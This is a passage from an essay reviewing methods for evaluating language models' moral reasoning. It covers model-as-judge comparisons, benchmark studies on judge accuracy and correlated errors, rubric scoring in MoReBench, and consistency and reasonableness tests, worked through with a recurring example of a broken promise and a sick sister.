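Comparative judgement doesn't avoid the problem. A judge who compared the models case by case would prefer A in three, B in one and neither in six, so A would win three to one. If the researcher instead asked for one overall judgement on all ten pairs of replies, each judge would apply her own weights, which nobody else would know.

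The ranking holds for a wide range of weights, though. If the grave case counts *w* and each minor case counts 1, A scores 9 points and B scores *w* + 6, so B is ahead whenever *w* is more than 3. One person might set the weight at 5, another at 1,000, and a third might think that no number of minor failings could outweigh a life. They would disagree about the scores, but all of them would rank B first. A researcher can therefore report the range of weights over which a ranking holds, so that readers can check whether their own view falls inside it. This is another example of Sen's partial ordering, since people can agree on the comparison while disagreeing about the weights.

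People stop agreeing on this as the trade-off gets closer. If B made 40 more minor mistakes than A on a longer test, the grave case would have to outweigh 40 minor ones for B to be more ethical. Reasonable people might start to disagree about whether it does, depending on how minor the mistakes were.

One model ranks above another regardless of how the cases are weighted only if it does at least as well on every case and better on at least one, assuming all weights are positive. This becomes rarer as tests get longer. Suppose A is right 90 per cent of the time, B is right 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that A meets this condition is about 47 per cent with ten cases, and less than one in a thousand with 100. Real models tend to fail on the same cases, which makes it more likely, but a single case that B alone gets right is enough to make the ranking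 depend on the weights.

Researchers can get part of the benefit by grouping cases by how grave they are. If A makes fewer mistakes than B in both the grave and the minor group, they can rank A above B without deciding how many minor mistakes equal a grave one. They still have to decide which group each case belongs to and treat all the cases within a group as equally important.

### Comparing models against a constitution

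Ruth Chang assumes that one thing can be better than another only in some respect, so a comparison is incomplete until we name the respect. "Mozart is better than Michelangelo" could be about creativity, chess or spelling. The respect can cover several qualities. "Goodness as a career", for example, might be no more than a list that includes salary, interest and time for family life.

A constitution supplies a list of this kind. When EigenBench's judges apply the Deep Ecology constitution, they compare answers with that document, so "Kimi K2 is more ethical than Grok 4" becomes "Kimi K2's answers are closer to these values than Grok 4's". Even an error theorist can accept the second claim, just as an atheist can say which of two sermons is closer to Catholic teaching. The same is true of an accuracy score reported against a declared standard. Someone who thinks Deep Ecology is a terrible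 guide to life can accept the claim too, and treat Kimi K2's first place as a reason to use another model.

The claim does need judges to share a reading of the text. Take the Universal Kindness criterion that a response "considers impacts on all potentially affected parties". Suppose one reply to the woman with the sick sister mentions the sister, the children, the friend and the friend's new neighbours, but offers no help to any of them. Another mentions only the children and the friend, and suggests something useful for each. Judges who take "considers" to mean "mentions" will prefer the first reply, while those who take it to mean "takes into account in the advice" will prefer the second. If half the judges read it each way, the ranking mixes two standards, and "closer to these values" has no single meaning.

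Researchers can test whether judges apply the criteria consistently without taking any position on ethics. They can ask judges to apply one criterion at a time to the same pairs of replies, find the criteria on which the judges disagree, and rewrite those criteria with examples. Agreement would make clear what the ranking measures, though it wouldn't prove that the judges had understood the criteria as their writers intended.

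The word "closer" also brings back the problem of weights. If A fits five of the eight criteria better and B fits the other three better, the constitution doesn't determine which is closer overall unless it specifies which criteria take priority. EigenBench's judges make one overall choice for each pair, so each judge sets its own priorities. Writing priorities into the constitution would make them public and let readers see exactly where they disagree with the ranking.

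Some criteria require a moral judgement. If a constitution asks for the response that "treats people fairly", a judge has to decide what is fair, whereas whether a reply mentions the friend is a matter of fact. A judge who thinks the sister's family should come first will read the fairness criterion differently from one who thinks a promise holds no matter who falls ill. The more a constitution relies on words like "fair", "cruel" and "respectful", the more of the original disagreement about ethics will reappear as disagreement about what the text means.

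## Do the two methods rank models in the same order?

Most of the evidence on this question comes from subjects such as mathematics and science, where nobody disputes the answer key. Researchers hide the key from the judges, rank the models by the judges' choices, and use the key to check the ranking.

### Benchmarks with known answers

In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) ranked between 10 and 27 models on each of five benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics), SimpleQA (short factual questions), MMLU-Pro (hard questions from many subjects), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH, a mixture of reasoning tasks). They removed the options from multiple-choice questions, so the models had to write out their answers. A judge model then read two answers to the same question and chose the one it was more confident was correct. They collected between 5,000 and 115,000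 of these choices per benchmark and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to them.

With gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, as the judge, the comparative ranking had a Spearman correlation above 0.9 with the accuracy ranking on four of the benchmarks. On those four, 6 to 9 per cent of the pairs of models were in the wrong order, compared with about 20 per cent on SimpleQA. The paper's abstract gives the 0.9 figure without mentioning this exception, but the correlation for 11 models can't reach 0.9 when a fifth of the pairs are in the wrong order.

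The table uses Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of models in the same order, 0 if they agree on half the pairs and −1 if they agree on none. The figures in brackets are for direct judging, where the judge marked each answer separately as correct or incorrect, also without seeing the key.

| Judge | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | SimpleQA | GSM8K | BBH |
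|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.88 (0.91) | 0.82 (0.87) | 0.56 (0.24) | 0.85 (0.91) | 0.85 (0.90) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.88 (0.85) | 0.78 (0.91) | 0.71 (0.66) | 0.87 (0.86) | 0.90 (0.85) |
| o3 | 0.73 (0.88) | 0.82 (0.69) | 0.82 (0.96) | 0.86 (0.89) | 0.87 (0.85) |
| phi-4 | 0.91 (−0.09) | 0.51 (0.07) | 0.16 (−0.48) | 0.59 (0.19) | 0.85 (0.44) |
| gemma-3-27b | 0.88 (0.67) | 0.69 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.67) | 0.70 (0.71) | 0.74 (0.62) |

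A judge can be bad at a task and still rank other models on it fairly well. When gpt-oss-20b answers SimpleQA questions itself, it gets only 4.9 per cent right, yet its comparisons put about 80 per cent of the pairs in the right order, against 62 per cent for its direct marks. Comparison beat direct judging for three of the four weak judges on SimpleQA, and Remeli and Hardt conclude that comparison is more robust when the judge's ability is unknown. But comparison can beat direct judging and still give a poor ranking, as with Phi-4, whose comparisons got 58 per cent of the pairs right, where a random order would get 50 per cent on average.

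Among the weak judges, only gemma-3-27b gave a reasonable ranking. It marked 91 per cent of attempted answers as correct, so its individual marks were nearly useless, but its few "incorrect" marks fell mostly on the least accurate models.

The models also differed widely in ability, with accuracy on SimpleQA running from about 4 to 54 per cent. Ordering models across such a range is easier than ordering the five best. Remeli and Hardt dropped some models so that any two differed by at least one percentage point in accuracy, but this had little effect on the result. On GSM8K, tau fell only from 0.85 to 0.82 when they put the dropped models back.

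Correcting for length, formatting and the judge's preference for models from its own developer changed the rankings only slightly. In almost 58 per cent of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge had to choose for some other reason. When the team used only these pairs, tau was still 0.68, compared with 0.80 for all pairs. The judge must therefore have been responding to something related to accuracy.

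Part of it was a fault that Remeli and Hardt call echo, in which a model keeps repeating itself after giving its final answer. In an experiment with o3 as the judge, adding echo to one answer reduced its chance of winning from 65 to 29 per cent. Echo had no clear effect when only one of the two answers was right, although that test had just 108 pairs. On BBH, echo appeared in none of GPT-4o's answers and 98 per cent of those from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, so penalising it helped to rank the models correctly. Penalising a cue unrelated to accuracy would not have helped, and penalising one that was more common in good answers would have done harm.

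### EigenBench on science questions

Chang and colleagues ran a similar check on EigenBench, in which the competing models are also the judges. They used 448 questions from GPQA and 15 models, whose scores on an online leaderboard ranged from 30.8 to 84.0 per cent. Each judge saw a question and the letters that two models had chosen, and picked one. The judges saw no explanations, so style could not affect their choices. The resulting ranking had 12 of the 105 pairs of models in the wrong order, for a tau of 0.77. A random order would agree at least this well about once in 200,000 attempts.

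Beating a random order is a weak test, though. Of the twelve pairs the method ordered wrongly, eleven were among the nine most accurate models, which is 31 per cent of the pairs in that group. Kimi K2 was third on the leaderboard with 75.8 per cent, but the method ranked it eighth, just behind Llama 4 Scout with 57.2 per cent. The leaderboard may have tested the models under different settings, which could explain some of the mismatch.

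A judge choosing between two letters will presumably tend to pick the one it would have given. A model therefore scores well when other models share its answers. The method works on GPQA to the extent that models agree more on right answers than on wrong ones. If most of the models had learned the same wrong answer to a question, giving it would raise their scores.

Chang and colleagues say the result strongly supports using EigenBench for subjective traits, where there is no ground truth. That claim seems too strong. The result shows that their statistics can recover an order when there is a fact that many judges can detect, but it doesn't show that there is such a fact about kindness, or that the judges can detect it in a long reply.

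### When the order survives

Suppose model A is right on 80 per cent of questions and model B on 70 per cent, and their mistakes are independent. Exactly one of them is then right on 38 per cent of questions, and suppose the judge picks the right answer in 90 per cent of those cases. If the judge chooses at random on the other 62 per cent of questions, A wins 54 per cent of all comparisons. If the judge likes B's style and picks B on 57 per cent of those questions instead, B wins 50.3 per cent of all comparisons and ranks above A, although A is more accurate.

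| | Share of cases | A wins (coin toss) | A wins (B's style preferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A is right | 24% | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| Only B is right | 14% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Both right or both wrong | 62% | 31.0% | 26.7% |
| Total | 100% | 54.0% | 49.7% |

With the coin toss, A wins more often and the ranking is correct. A mild preference for B's style would rank B above A, and more comparisons wouldn't correct the error.

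A's advantage is the gap in accuracy multiplied by how far the judge is above chance on the cases that separate the models, here 10 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 4 percentage points. The preference for B's style takes away 62 × (0.57 − 0.50) = 4.3 points. If B were right 77 per cent of the time, A's advantage would be only 1.2 points, and a 52 to 48 preference for B's style would cancel it.

The two methods are therefore most likely to rank models in the same order when the models are far apart in accuracy, the judge is accurate on the questions where they differ, and its preferences on other questions are neutral or happen to favour the better model. Remeli and Hardt's benchmarks seem to have met these conditions fairly well.

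### What can be recovered without labels

In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) worked out when a judge's marks are enough to recover the true order. Suppose the judge marks each reply "good" or "bad". Even when the judge's error rates are unknown, ranking the models by their share of "good" marks gives the right order if there are enough replies, the judge is better than chance, and it makes each kind of error equally often for every model.

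Suppose the judge passes 90 per cent of good replies and 30 per cent of bad ones. If 80 of model A's 100 replies are good and 70 of model B's are, A gets 72 + 6 = 78 passes and B gets 63 + 9 = 72. The judge makes mistakes but still ranks the models correctly. If B's style leads the judge to pass 60 per cent of B's bad replies, B gets 63 + 18 = 81 passes and ranks above A.

Equal treatment is not always enough when there are three or more grades. Suppose the judge gives these marks to 100 replies from each model, with "bad" counting as 1, "acceptable" as 2 and "good" as 3.

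| | Bad | Acceptable | Good | True average if every mark is correct | True average if half of all good replies were marked "acceptable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 70 | 20 | 2.10 | 2.30 |
| Model B | 30 | 35 | 35 | 2.05 | 2.40 |

Model A is better if the marks are correct, and model B is better if the judge gives its top grade too rarely. The judge treats both models alike in either case, and we can't tell from the marks which case we are in.

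Vossler and colleagues also tested real judges, and their results partly support Remeli and Hardt. For 19 models, Bradley–Terry rankings correlated with the true order at 0.90 on GPQA, 0.89 on MMLU-Pro and 0.77 on a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems. But the 95 per cent intervals around the ranks contained the true rank only 37 to 47 per cent of the time. The intervals were much too narrow because they allowed for chance but not for flaws in the judges.

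Other methods don't require knowledge of the judge but make a different assumption. *Ranking Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Dhurandhar, Nair and colleagues, 2024) assumes that an expert and a merely knowledgeable person can both recognise a novice. Models evaluated each other in groups of three to find the worst in each group, and the resulting rankings came close to the true ones on tasks such as summarising and multiple-choice questions. It is less clear that a model with good moral judgement and one with fairly good judgement would agree on which model had the worst.

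Even an accurate judge can rank models in the wrong order. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) considers a judge whose own answers serve as the key on two-option questions. Suppose the judge is right on 80 questions out of 100. Models A and B are right on the same 80, and A is also right on 10 of the others and B on 15. B is better, with 95 right answers to A's 90. But A disagrees with the judge on 10 questions and B on 15, so the judge gives A 90 marks and B only 85. When every model is right wherever the judge is right, each additional right answer lowers a model's score by one mark.

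The usual remedy is to collect a few reliable labels and use them to correct the judge's pass rate. Suppose a judge passes 85 per cent of a model's 10,000 replies. On 200 replies that experts have also marked, the judge passes 86 per cent and the experts pass 80 per cent. The judge's pass rate is about 6 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 79 per cent.

Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction of this sort can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half, however many judgements the judge makes. In their experiments, larger savings were rare and occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

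### Does this carry over to ethics?

No published study appears to have ranked the same models by both methods on the same moral cases. The closest is the experiment by Kilov and colleagues, whose Bradley–Terry scores compare models with people, not with an answer key. The scores also show that a comparative ranking may depend on which skill is judged. On the published cases, for example, Llama 3.3 was the only model significantly better than people at reaching clear conclusions, but it had no reliable advantage at identifying what mattered in a case.

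Remeli and Hardt limit their conclusion to "this verifiable setting", and there are good reasons not to extend it to ethics without testing it there. On science questions, researchers can measure how often a judge is wrong and whether its error rate is the same for every model. They can't do this on moral questions without labels. A judge trained to favour caution, for instance, might penalise a cautious model's mistakes less than a blunt model's.

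The closest evidence is about safety. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges. The models averaged 92 per cent accuracy on RewardBench, a general test for judges, but only 71 per cent on 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about the safety of replies.

They also tended to make the same mistakes. The average correlation between their errors on the safety pairs was 0.60, where 0 would mean their errors were unrelated. By the formula that Hossain and colleagues use, three judges with this correlation provide about as much evidence as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.60) ≈ 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 68 per cent of the time, no better than the average judge.

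Choosing judges from different companies may not fix this. On RewardBench, the errors of leading models from different companies were about as strongly correlated as those of three Gemini models. Adding five weaker open models to a panel of six leading ones did raise the accuracy of the majority vote on the safety pairs from 67 to 71 per cent, presumably because the weaker models made different mistakes. But a four-point gain on 300 pairs could be chance.

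Unanimous agreement among judges doesn't guarantee that they are right, either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1 per cent). If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected.

Common training is a plausible cause of these shared errors, but Hossain and colleagues' experiment doesn't identify the cause. It is also less certain in ethics which answers are errors, and the experiment's figures count any departure from the reference label as one. If the people who supplied the labels had a blind spot, judges who all disagreed with them might be right. But if the judges share a prejudice that one model lacks, they mark that model down for its better answers, as happened to model B in the example with 95 right answers.

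The two methods can rank models differently even on clear moral cases, because good models, like a good judge, should recognise the right verdict in most of them. Suppose A is right on 98 per cent of clear cases and B on 96 per cent, with independent mistakes. They will be both right or both wrong 94 per cent of the time. If the judge splits evenly between them in those cases and is right on 90 per cent of the others, A will win 50.8 per cent of comparisons. A 51 to 49 preference for B's replies when both are right or both are wrong would reverse the order.

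This reversal wouldn't necessarily be a mistake, because when two replies give the same moral verdict, one may still be more ethical, like the one that also suggested ringing the friend. The two methods could rank models differently because the judges were biased, or because they noticed something that accuracy leaves out. Comparing the final rankings wouldn't show which explanation is right.

### A test on high-consensus cases

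To settle the question for clear cases, a study would need several hundred cases, each with a verdict that at least 95 per cent of people in several countries accept. Russo and colleagues' collection of dilemmas could be a starting point because it records how much people agreed on each one, although those people were Reddit users. Some cases should mix the important details with irrelevant ones. Otherwise all the models may score close to 100 per cent, and the study could not rank them by accuracy.

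About 15 models, some far apart in accuracy and some close, would each write a short reply that ends in a plain verdict. The researchers would mark these verdicts against the labels to get the accuracy ranking. Judges would read the same replies in pairs, in both orders and without the labels. The judges should include people as well as models from several developers, and they should answer two questions:

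- Which reply is more likely to reach the right verdict?
- Which reply is more ethical?

The first question is close to the one Remeli and Hardt asked their judges, and the second is the one needed to rank ethics directly.

The researchers should then separate the pairs in which the verdicts differ from those in which they match. Where they differ, the researchers can use the labels to measure how often each judge chooses the right verdict, and whether that rate is the same for every model. This takes many cases, because two models that are right 96 and 92 per cent of the time, with independent mistakes, would differ on only about 57 cases out of 500. Where the verdicts match, the researchers could have all the replies rewritten in one style and check whether the judges' preferences stay the same.

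Comparison could reasonably replace labels on cases like these if the judges usually chose the right verdict and their answers to the first question reproduced the accuracy ranking, but not if they often chose the wrong verdict. If the rankings differed only because of pairs with matching verdicts, and the judges kept their preferences after the rewriting, they would probably be responding to the content of the advice. A separate study would then be needed to find out whether those preferences were justified.

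A good result on cases where nearly everyone agrees would be much weaker evidence about disputed cases. A moral bias that the judges share might never show up in the agreed cases, and where it did matter, there would be no agreed label to check their judgements against.

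## Can moral decisions be scored without a correct verdict or a rival model?

When reasonable people disagree about a case, an accuracy score depends on whose answer the researcher recorded, and a comparative ranking depends on what the judges prefer. Snoswell and colleagues propose instead evaluating whether a model is reasonable. They argue that people in a diverse society expect each other to be reasonable, since they cannot expect everyone to share their moral views.

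### Reasonable verdicts instead of correct ones

The proposal draws on the political philosopher John Rawls, who argued that reasonable people can go on disagreeing about moral questions. This condition is known as reasonable pluralism. Since people have no access to a moral truth that would settle their disagreements, Rawls thought they should make cooperation their goal. Snoswell and colleagues think that most moral problems above a certain level of complexity are open to this kind of disagreement. They want a model to meet four requirements, illustrated here with the woman who has promised to help a friend move house and whose sister then falls ill:

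1. Its verdicts fall within an acceptable range. Going to the sister is acceptable, and so is keeping the promise while a neighbour looks after the children. Leaving two small children alone all day is not.
2. It can justify its verdicts with adequate reasons, and these are the reasons that actually produced the verdicts.
3. It is consistent across morally similar cases.
4. Its mistakes are reasonable ones. Wrongly assuming that the sister has nobody else to ask is an understandable mistake, but assuming that small children can look after themselves is not.

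People could cooperate with such a model even if they disagreed with some of its verdicts, because they could predict how it would respond to a reason and take precautions against its mistakes. Snoswell and colleagues would also let users or communities steer the model towards their values, as long as it stayed within the acceptable range.

They acknowledge that Rawls had a narrower idea of the reasonable and applied it specifically to politics. Extending it makes most sense for an AI agent that acts among people with different values. It is less clear that the idea suits private advice, because the woman may want the best answer to her problem, not just one her fellow citizens could accept.

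The four requirements set a direction for research but aren't yet a test. Few of the surveyed papers assess whether verdicts are reasonable, but researchers have made more progress on scoring reasons.

### Scoring reasons with a rubric

*MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, scores a model's reasoning against a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should contain or avoid. In 59 per cent of its 1,000 scenarios a person needs advice, and in the rest an AI system has to act on its own. The team recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, about two-thirds of whom had doctorates. For each scenario, one expert wrote at least 20 criteria and another reviewed them, which produced 23,018 in total. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically harmful to the answer) to +3 (essential).

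In one scenario, Alex, the strongest climber on a Himalayan expedition, shows signs of altitude sickness, and the leader has to decide whether to push on for the sake of medical research. An answer earns 3 points for considering that Alex's illness could signal danger for the others, and loses 3 for recommending that the team leave him behind with a colleague.

Here is an invented rubric for the case of the promise and the sick sister. As before, both models tell the woman to go to her sister. Model A's only reason is that family always comes first. Model B points out that the children need an adult and that the friend was counting on the woman, and it suggests she offer the friend help on Sunday.

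| Criterion | Weight | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises that the children need an adult | +3 | No | Yes |
| Recognises that the promise gives the friend a claim on her | +3 | No | Yes |
| States a rule for deciding which obligation comes first | +2 | Yes | No |
| Suggests a way to make it up to the friend | +1 | No | Yes |
| Advises her to lie to the friend | −3 | No | No |

A model's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it satisfies, divided by the sum of all the weights, ignoring minus signs. A model satisfies a negative criterion by avoiding what it describes. The weights here add up to 12. Model A gets 2 + 3 = 5, or 42 per cent, and model B gets 3 + 3 + 1 + 3 = 10, or 83 per cent. If model B had also told the woman to invent an illness, its score would have been 58 per cent.

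A blank reply would score 25 per cent on this rubric because it contains no advice to lie. Negative criteria are rarer in *MoReBench*, where a blank reply would score about 10 per cent under the overall mix of weights.

### What the rubric scores show

Chiu and colleagues applied the rubrics to the thinking traces of 14 models from 2025. A thinking trace is the text a reasoning model produces before its answer, though for closed models researchers often see only a generated summary of it. The team used a smaller model, gpt-oss-120b, to judge whether each trace met each criterion.

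| What the criteria check | Average share satisfied |
|---|---|
| Identifying the relevant considerations | 52.7% |
| Reasoning clearly | 53.6% |
| Explaining how the considerations bear on each other | 47.9% |
| Helping with the decision | 50.1% |
| Avoiding harmful or illegal advice | 81.1% |

The models did much better at avoiding harm than at anything else. Part of the difference probably comes from the scoring, because a model can satisfy a negative criterion without doing anything but has to write something relevant to satisfy a positive one.

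The scores correlated only weakly (−0.25 to 0.22) with the models' results on tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge, and with their popularity with users. Chiu and colleagues conclude that these measures can't predict moral reasoning, but the evidence for that is weak because it comes from only 14 models. With so few, a measured correlation of 0.22 is compatible with a true one anywhere between about −0.4 and 0.7.

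Larger models also tended to score lower than smaller ones from the same family. Chiu and colleagues suggest that small models spell out more steps, which gives them more chances to meet a criterion. They therefore report a second score that corrects for length, dividing the first score by the average trace length in thousands of characters. A model that scored 60 with traces averaging 3,000 characters would drop to 20, while one that scored 30 with traces averaging 1,000 would stay at 30. After this correction, the largest model came first in four of the five families.

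Kierans and colleagues object that the correction rewards models for satisfying criteria in few words without showing how they reasoned. They also point out that mentioning a consideration is different from using it. Model B could mention the friend's claim, then ignore it, and still earn the 3 points.

The wording of the criteria also greatly affects scores. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), which Lazar co-wrote, reanalyses the public half of *MoReBench*. The benchmark's instructions ask for criteria that most good responses would meet, whatever line of argument they take. GPT-5.4 checked 11,450 criteria against this instruction and proposed more general wording for those that failed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the proposals. Together they changed 44 per cent of the criteria. Rescoring the same responses with the revised criteria raised the average for 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3.

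Some of that rise was inevitable, since looser criteria are easier to meet. The only evidence that the original criteria were too specific also comes from the models themselves. GPT-5.4 moved up from ninth to fifth under the wording it had proposed, although scores in the middle of the ranking are so close that this may mean little. The same responses can average 71 or 89 depending on how the criteria are phrased, so neither average measures how good a model's moral reasoning is in absolute terms.

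### Consistent choices

Consistency tests check whether a model's own answers conflict. Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, used a method from economics to test whether a model chooses as if it were maximising a *utility function*, a rule that gives each option a number. A model that does this always chooses the available option with the highest number. If its choices form a loop, with X preferred to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, no utility function can explain them.

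Seror tested 39 models in October 2024. Each model rated five statements from 0 to 5. One statement was about whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm, and another was about risking harm to a few people to save many. In the first round, the model could choose its ratings freely. In each of up to 160 further rounds, it had to choose one of 100 listed sets of five ratings.

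The lists forced trade-offs. In one type of round, the five ratings had to add up to 12 with the first counted twice, so a model could choose 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 (6 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 12). To agree one step more strongly with the first statement, it had to lower its other ratings by two steps in total. In other rounds, a different statement counted double, and the ratings for some statements were measured down from 5 instead of up from 0.

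A model with stable preferences could still appear inconsistent, because its favourite set might be missing from the 100 on the list. Seror therefore compared each model with 1,000 simulated choosers that picked at random from the same lists. A model passed at the 5 per cent level if at most 5 per cent of the random choosers matched or exceeded its consistency.

Seven of the 39 models passed. On average, about two would pass by chance, so the result is unlikely to be luck, but the test couldn't distinguish the other 32 from random choosers at that level. The seven were more consistent than random choice, but not perfectly consistent.

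Seror warns that consistent answers don't establish moral understanding. They don't establish good morals either, since a model that always preferred the set of ratings most favourable to risking people's lives and using their data without consent could pass easily. The preferences might not be about morality at all, because a model that ignored the statements and favoured middling ratings would also look consistent. The ideal answers Seror estimated for the seven models lay between 2.2 and 3.06, close to the middle of the scale.

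Consistency across different cases is more informative because it can set an upper limit on accuracy. Suppose a researcher writes 100 pairs of cases that differ only in irrelevant details, and each case has one right answer. If a model gives opposite verdicts on 20 of the pairs, it must be wrong about one case in each of them. At least 20 of its 200 verdicts are therefore wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed 90 per cent, even if nobody knows which verdicts are wrong. Consistency doesn't set a lower limit, because a model can be consistently wrong.

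### Testing what a verdict depends on

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* paper co-written by May, calls for evidence that a model responds to the right features of a case. It distinguishes moral competence, which is giving appropriate answers for morally relevant reasons, from mere performance. The distinction matters for predicting what a model will do, because a model that has memorised the usual verdict on broken promises may fail when a new case calls for a different one, while a competent model should adapt.

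According to UAB Reporter, the paper proposes asking models questions that are new to them and make it hard to guess what the questioner wants to hear. One involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. The paper also proposes giving a model the same case in several wordings and formats, and changing details that should or shouldn't affect the verdict. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, while the day of the week shouldn't matter.

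For the woman and her sister, a few such changes might look like this.

| Change to the case | Should the advice to go to the sister change? |
|---|---|
| Everything happens on a Sunday | No |
| The children's father is at home and well | Yes |
| The friend will lose her belongings if nobody helps her move | Perhaps |

A model that always answers "go to the sister" gets the first change right and the second wrong. A model that changes its advice whenever the text changes gets the first wrong and the second right. A test therefore needs both kinds of change, and including both makes it better than an ordinary consistency test. The third row is harder to use, because reasonable people may disagree about how much the friend's belongings should count.

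Haas and colleagues want both adversarial tests, which try to make a model fail, and confirmatory tests, which look for evidence of competence. They also note that morality varies between cultures and areas of life, and suggest that developing tests for particular cultures may take a global initiative. May doubts that current systems are morally competent, but he says the tests that could show whether they are don't exist yet.

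### Shared data on what moral theories require

In an August 2026 position paper, Kierans and colleagues call for a standard for judging whether a model applies moral principles correctly. They think researchers often measure only whether a model's outputs reflect what people care about, then claim to have measured whether it can apply principles.

Caring about harm, for example, doesn't settle what to do about it. A utilitarian adds up the harm to everyone affected. A Kantian refuses to use one person merely as a means, whatever the total, and a virtue ethicist asks what a compassionate person would do. A questionnaire may show that a model treats harm as important without showing that it could apply any of these principles.

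Kierans and colleagues call for shared datasets, which would record each theory's principles, the rules that follow from them and how they apply in particular cases. Researchers could then test whether a model recognises a relevant principle, applies it in a simple case and resolves conflicts between principles. They would score the reasoning separately from the verdict, since a model can reach the expected verdict by bad reasoning, or an unexpected one by good reasoning.

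*MoReBench* has a small companion dataset of 150 scenarios, with rubrics that each follow one of five theories. Models averaged 65.9 per cent on Kantian ethics and 64.8 on utilitarianism, but 58.0 on virtue ethics and 56.7 on contractarianism, which bases morality on what self-interested people would agree to. These differences could mean that models know the first two theories better, or that the experts wrote easier criteria for those theories. A shared dataset would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

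### What somebody still has to decide

None of these methods needs a single correct verdict for each case or a second model for comparison, but most still need someone to settle a moral question before scoring starts.

| Method | What the researcher has to decide first |
|---|---|
| Rubric | Which considerations count, and how much |
| Range of reasonable verdicts | Which verdicts are unacceptable |
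| Consistency across similar cases | Which cases are morally alike |
| Changing the details of a case | Which details should affect the verdict |
| Applying a moral theory | What the theory implies |
| Seror's utility test | Nothing about morality |

Seror's test needs no moral standard, so it can't distinguish a kind model from a cruel one. The other methods have a ground truth in the sense that matters for scoring, since each compares a model's answer with something that people have recorded as correct. Calling it correct is a claim about morality itself, except in tests of a moral theory, where it is only a claim about what the theory implies.

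The Himalayan rubric shows how much a list of considerations can assume. An answer loses 3 points if it claims that one of the two options is universally correct. Someone who believes a leader must always turn back when a climber's life is at risk would lose as many points for saying so as for recommending that the team leave Alex behind. The benchmark's instructions also allow some criteria to specify a definite answer, mostly when an AI system acts on its own.

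Defenders of these methods can reply that people agree much more about which considerations matter than about the final verdict. The friend who thinks the woman should keep her promise and the sister who thinks she shouldn't would probably agree that the promise and the children's needs both matter. *MoReBench* relies on such agreement, since its reviewers were told to remove criteria that a substantial share of moral philosophers would reject.

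This reply is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. When two experts marked the same responses, their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If they would have agreed half the time by chance, this means they agreed on 87.5 per cent of their decisions. But they were deciding whether a response met a given criterion, so they could agree that an answer mentioned the friend's feelings even if they disagreed about whether it should.

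Chiu and colleagues also tested whether the rubrics favour one side of a dilemma. For 30 cases, one group of experts wrote high-quality arguments for a conclusion chosen at random, and a second group argued for the opposite conclusion. The groups' average scores, 0.53 and 0.55, did not differ significantly. But this comparison could miss a serious bias. Suppose every rubric favoured one of its two conclusions by 20 points. Because the first group's conclusions were random, each group would argue for the favoured side about half the time, and the two averages would still be nearly equal. The gap between the two arguments' scores within each case would be more informative.

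The reanalysis of *MoReBench* offers some indirect support. Three leading models wrote rubrics for 100 of the cases, and these covered 84 to 89 per cent of the experts' criteria by weight. That suggests considerable agreement about what matters, at least between the experts and models trained on human writing. However, a very small model, with three billion parameters, covered 81 per cent, so the check may have been easy to pass. On another set of 100 cases, a typical model's rubric included about five points that the expert's lacked and missed about two that the expert's included. Many of the models' extra points were about how to present an analysis and may not be moral considerations.

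In a better test, several philosophers would write rubrics for the same cases without seeing each other's work, and record their own verdicts. If the defenders are right, the rubrics should overlap much more than the verdicts do. In *MoReBench*, the second expert always started from the first one's draft, so the finished rubrics can't show how much the two would have agreed if they had worked independently.

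A range of reasonable verdicts raises the same question about where the range ends. A researcher would mark every option as acceptable or unacceptable and count how often the model's verdict is acceptable. This is an accuracy test with more than one right answer per item. It works better for genuine dilemmas, such as the lifeguard who can save only one of two twins, because saving either twin can count as acceptable. But it distinguishes less well between models. If two of four options are acceptable, random guessing scores 50 per cent, and two models that always stay within the range get the same score however much their advice differs.

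Snoswell and colleagues accept that a moral ground truth may be attainable in extreme cases, and a range of acceptable verdicts needs one only for the verdicts it excludes. People are very likely to agree that the woman shouldn't leave small children alone all day, even if they disagree about whether she should break her promise. The boundary is harder to draw in less extreme cases. The instructions for *MoReBench*'s reviewers discuss a parent who wonders whether to tolerate the other parent's occasional punishment of their child for the sake of a peaceful marriage. They warn that a firm "no" may overlook a counterargument, but allow each reviewer to reject punishing children in every case. Two reviewers who followed these instructions could therefore disagree about whether the same advice is acceptable.
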